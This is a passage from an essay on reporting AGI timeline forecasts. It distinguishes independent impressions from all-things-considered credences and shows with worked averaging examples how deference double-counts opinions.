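Ben therefore needs two numbers for the probability of AGI by the end of 2029. His independent impression is 5%. His all-things-considered belief, which also gives other people's conclusions their due weight, is about 28% if he counts Ana as a peer.

Lewis calls the two numbers "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered", and argues that in the second, your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other peer on almost any question. Lewis raises the objection that if everyone only deferred, nobody would discover anything. Keeping two numbers answers it, because people can develop and defend their own view without having to believe that it is probably right.

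Lewis also thinks a field should treat its dissenters this way. Lewis judges that the best contrarians are right more often than chance but wrong more often than right. When one of them attacks a consensus, other people should become less confident in it without switching sides.

When forecasters report only their all-things-considered credences, some opinions can be counted more than once. Lewis gives an example in which Adam's credence in a claim is 80% and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%, so the average is 53%. If Beatrice first averages her view with Adam's, she reports 60%. Charlie then averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60% instead of 53% because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times.

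The error grows if more people join. Suppose seven more arrive one at a time, each with an independent impression of 40%, and each reports the average of that impression and all the earlier reports. Each will report 60%. A listener will then hear one report of 80% and nine of 60%, and will put the average at 62%, although the ten independent impressions average 44%.

Lewis concludes that the independent impression is usually the more helpful number to publish. Zollman reports supporting evidence from experiments on information cascades, in which participants who ignored the crowd and acted on their private information sometimes helped later participants.

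Greenblatt follows a similar policy. In 2026 he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He said he usually gives numbers fairly close to his view before deferring to others, to avoid deference cascades. When he does defer, his distribution is a bit wider and its median somewhat later. He doesn't think the difference matters much, and he finds the two views hard to separate because he has talked to so many people.

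A single number of this kind suits someone combining forecasts, but someone who wants to know what Greenblatt would plan for needs his other number. When the two numbers are close, a note like his is enough. Ana's two numbers are 22 points apart, so she should publish both.

### Naming the people you defer to

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked one out, and that the rest may all be relying on the same ten or so people. The 2022 survey of forum users was an attempt to identify the people being relied on. Clarke also worried that groups of friends would settle on a shared date for no good reason.

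Clarke recommends saying whom you defer to and how, and asking others to do the same. One person might say they spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into a published model and haven't checked its assumptions. Another might say they defer to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. It is also fine to have no independent view and not to know whom to trust, but listeners should know that a person in that position has nothing to add to an average.

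An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments. As Clarke explained to a commenter, being persuaded by someone's argument isn't deferring to them. Deferring means shifting toward a view because of who holds it, without engaging with their reasons.

People can easily mistake one for the other. Another commenter warned that when a smart person gives technical reasons for a date, you may think you are weighing the reasons when you are trusting the person. Ana can test herself by imagining that this person changed their mind tomorrow without explaining why. If her independent impression would change, it already includes some deference to them.

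She should also watch for the opposite mistake. A third commenter described "anti-deference", in which people become more confident in short timelines because a critic they dislike, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, disagrees.

### A model statement

Ana could write:

> By AGI, I mean AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. These are my probabilities, as of 5 December 2026, that it arrives by the end of 2029, whether or not anyone slows AI down. My independent impression is 50%. This relies on METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, which I can't fully check. Without it, I would say 40%. All things considered, I believe 28%, which is the average of my 50% and Ben's independent impression of 5%. I give us equal weight because I think we are equally likely to be right. If you are combining forecasts, I suggest using my 50% and asking Ben for his own number.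 I would plan for 28%.

METR's estimate is a borderline case, since it is a measurement but also a conclusion that Ana partly takes on trust. She can include it in her independent impression as long as she says how much that impression depends on it.

A reader who disagrees with one of her choices can now redo the calculation. Someone who doesn't trust METR can replace 50% with 40%, which lowers the average to 22.5%. Someone who thinks Ben deserves three times Ana's weight gets 16%. If she had published only "28%", neither reader could have recalculated it.

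Ben would report both his initial forecast of 5% and his revised forecast of 28%. Ana's revised forecast would also be 28%, but anyone who read both reports could still see that the two forecasters started 45 points apart.

### What can go wrong

Readers may still double-count. If Ben sees only Ana's 28%, which already includes his view, and averages it with his own 5%, he gets 16%, which gives his own opinion three times the weight of hers. If a survey doesn't specify which forecast to report, some people will give the one they made before accounting for other people's views, and some the one they made after. If forecasts move closer together from one survey to the next while people's written reasons stay as far apart as before, double-counting may be the cause. Survey organizers can prevent most of this by asking for both forecasts in separate boxes.

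People may also quote whichever number is more dramatic. A journalist may report that Ana gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and a skeptic may quote Ben's 5%, although both believe the chance is 28%, all things considered. Such selective quoting is easy to spot because it leaves out the other number. Ana can make it less likely by stating her all-things-considered belief first when she speaks to the public, and by giving both numbers in the same sentence.

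The most serious risk is that a known dissenter may keep dissenting because people expect it. If conference organizers keep inviting Ben as the person with long timelines, he has an incentive to keep them. Publishing both his independent impression and his all-things-considered belief could make this worse, because he can revise the second whenever evidence counts against his view and leave the first unchanged.

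His earlier numbers provide a test. He gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived before then. If one arrives in 2027, his independent impression should rise to at least 10%, because AGI would have more time to follow than he probably assumed. If he still says 5%, he should be able to explain what else he has learned. He can make the test stricter by writing down now which events would change his independent impression, and by how much.

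Erdil seems to pass this kind of test. He is still one of the best-known people with long timelines, but his have shortened a lot since 2023.
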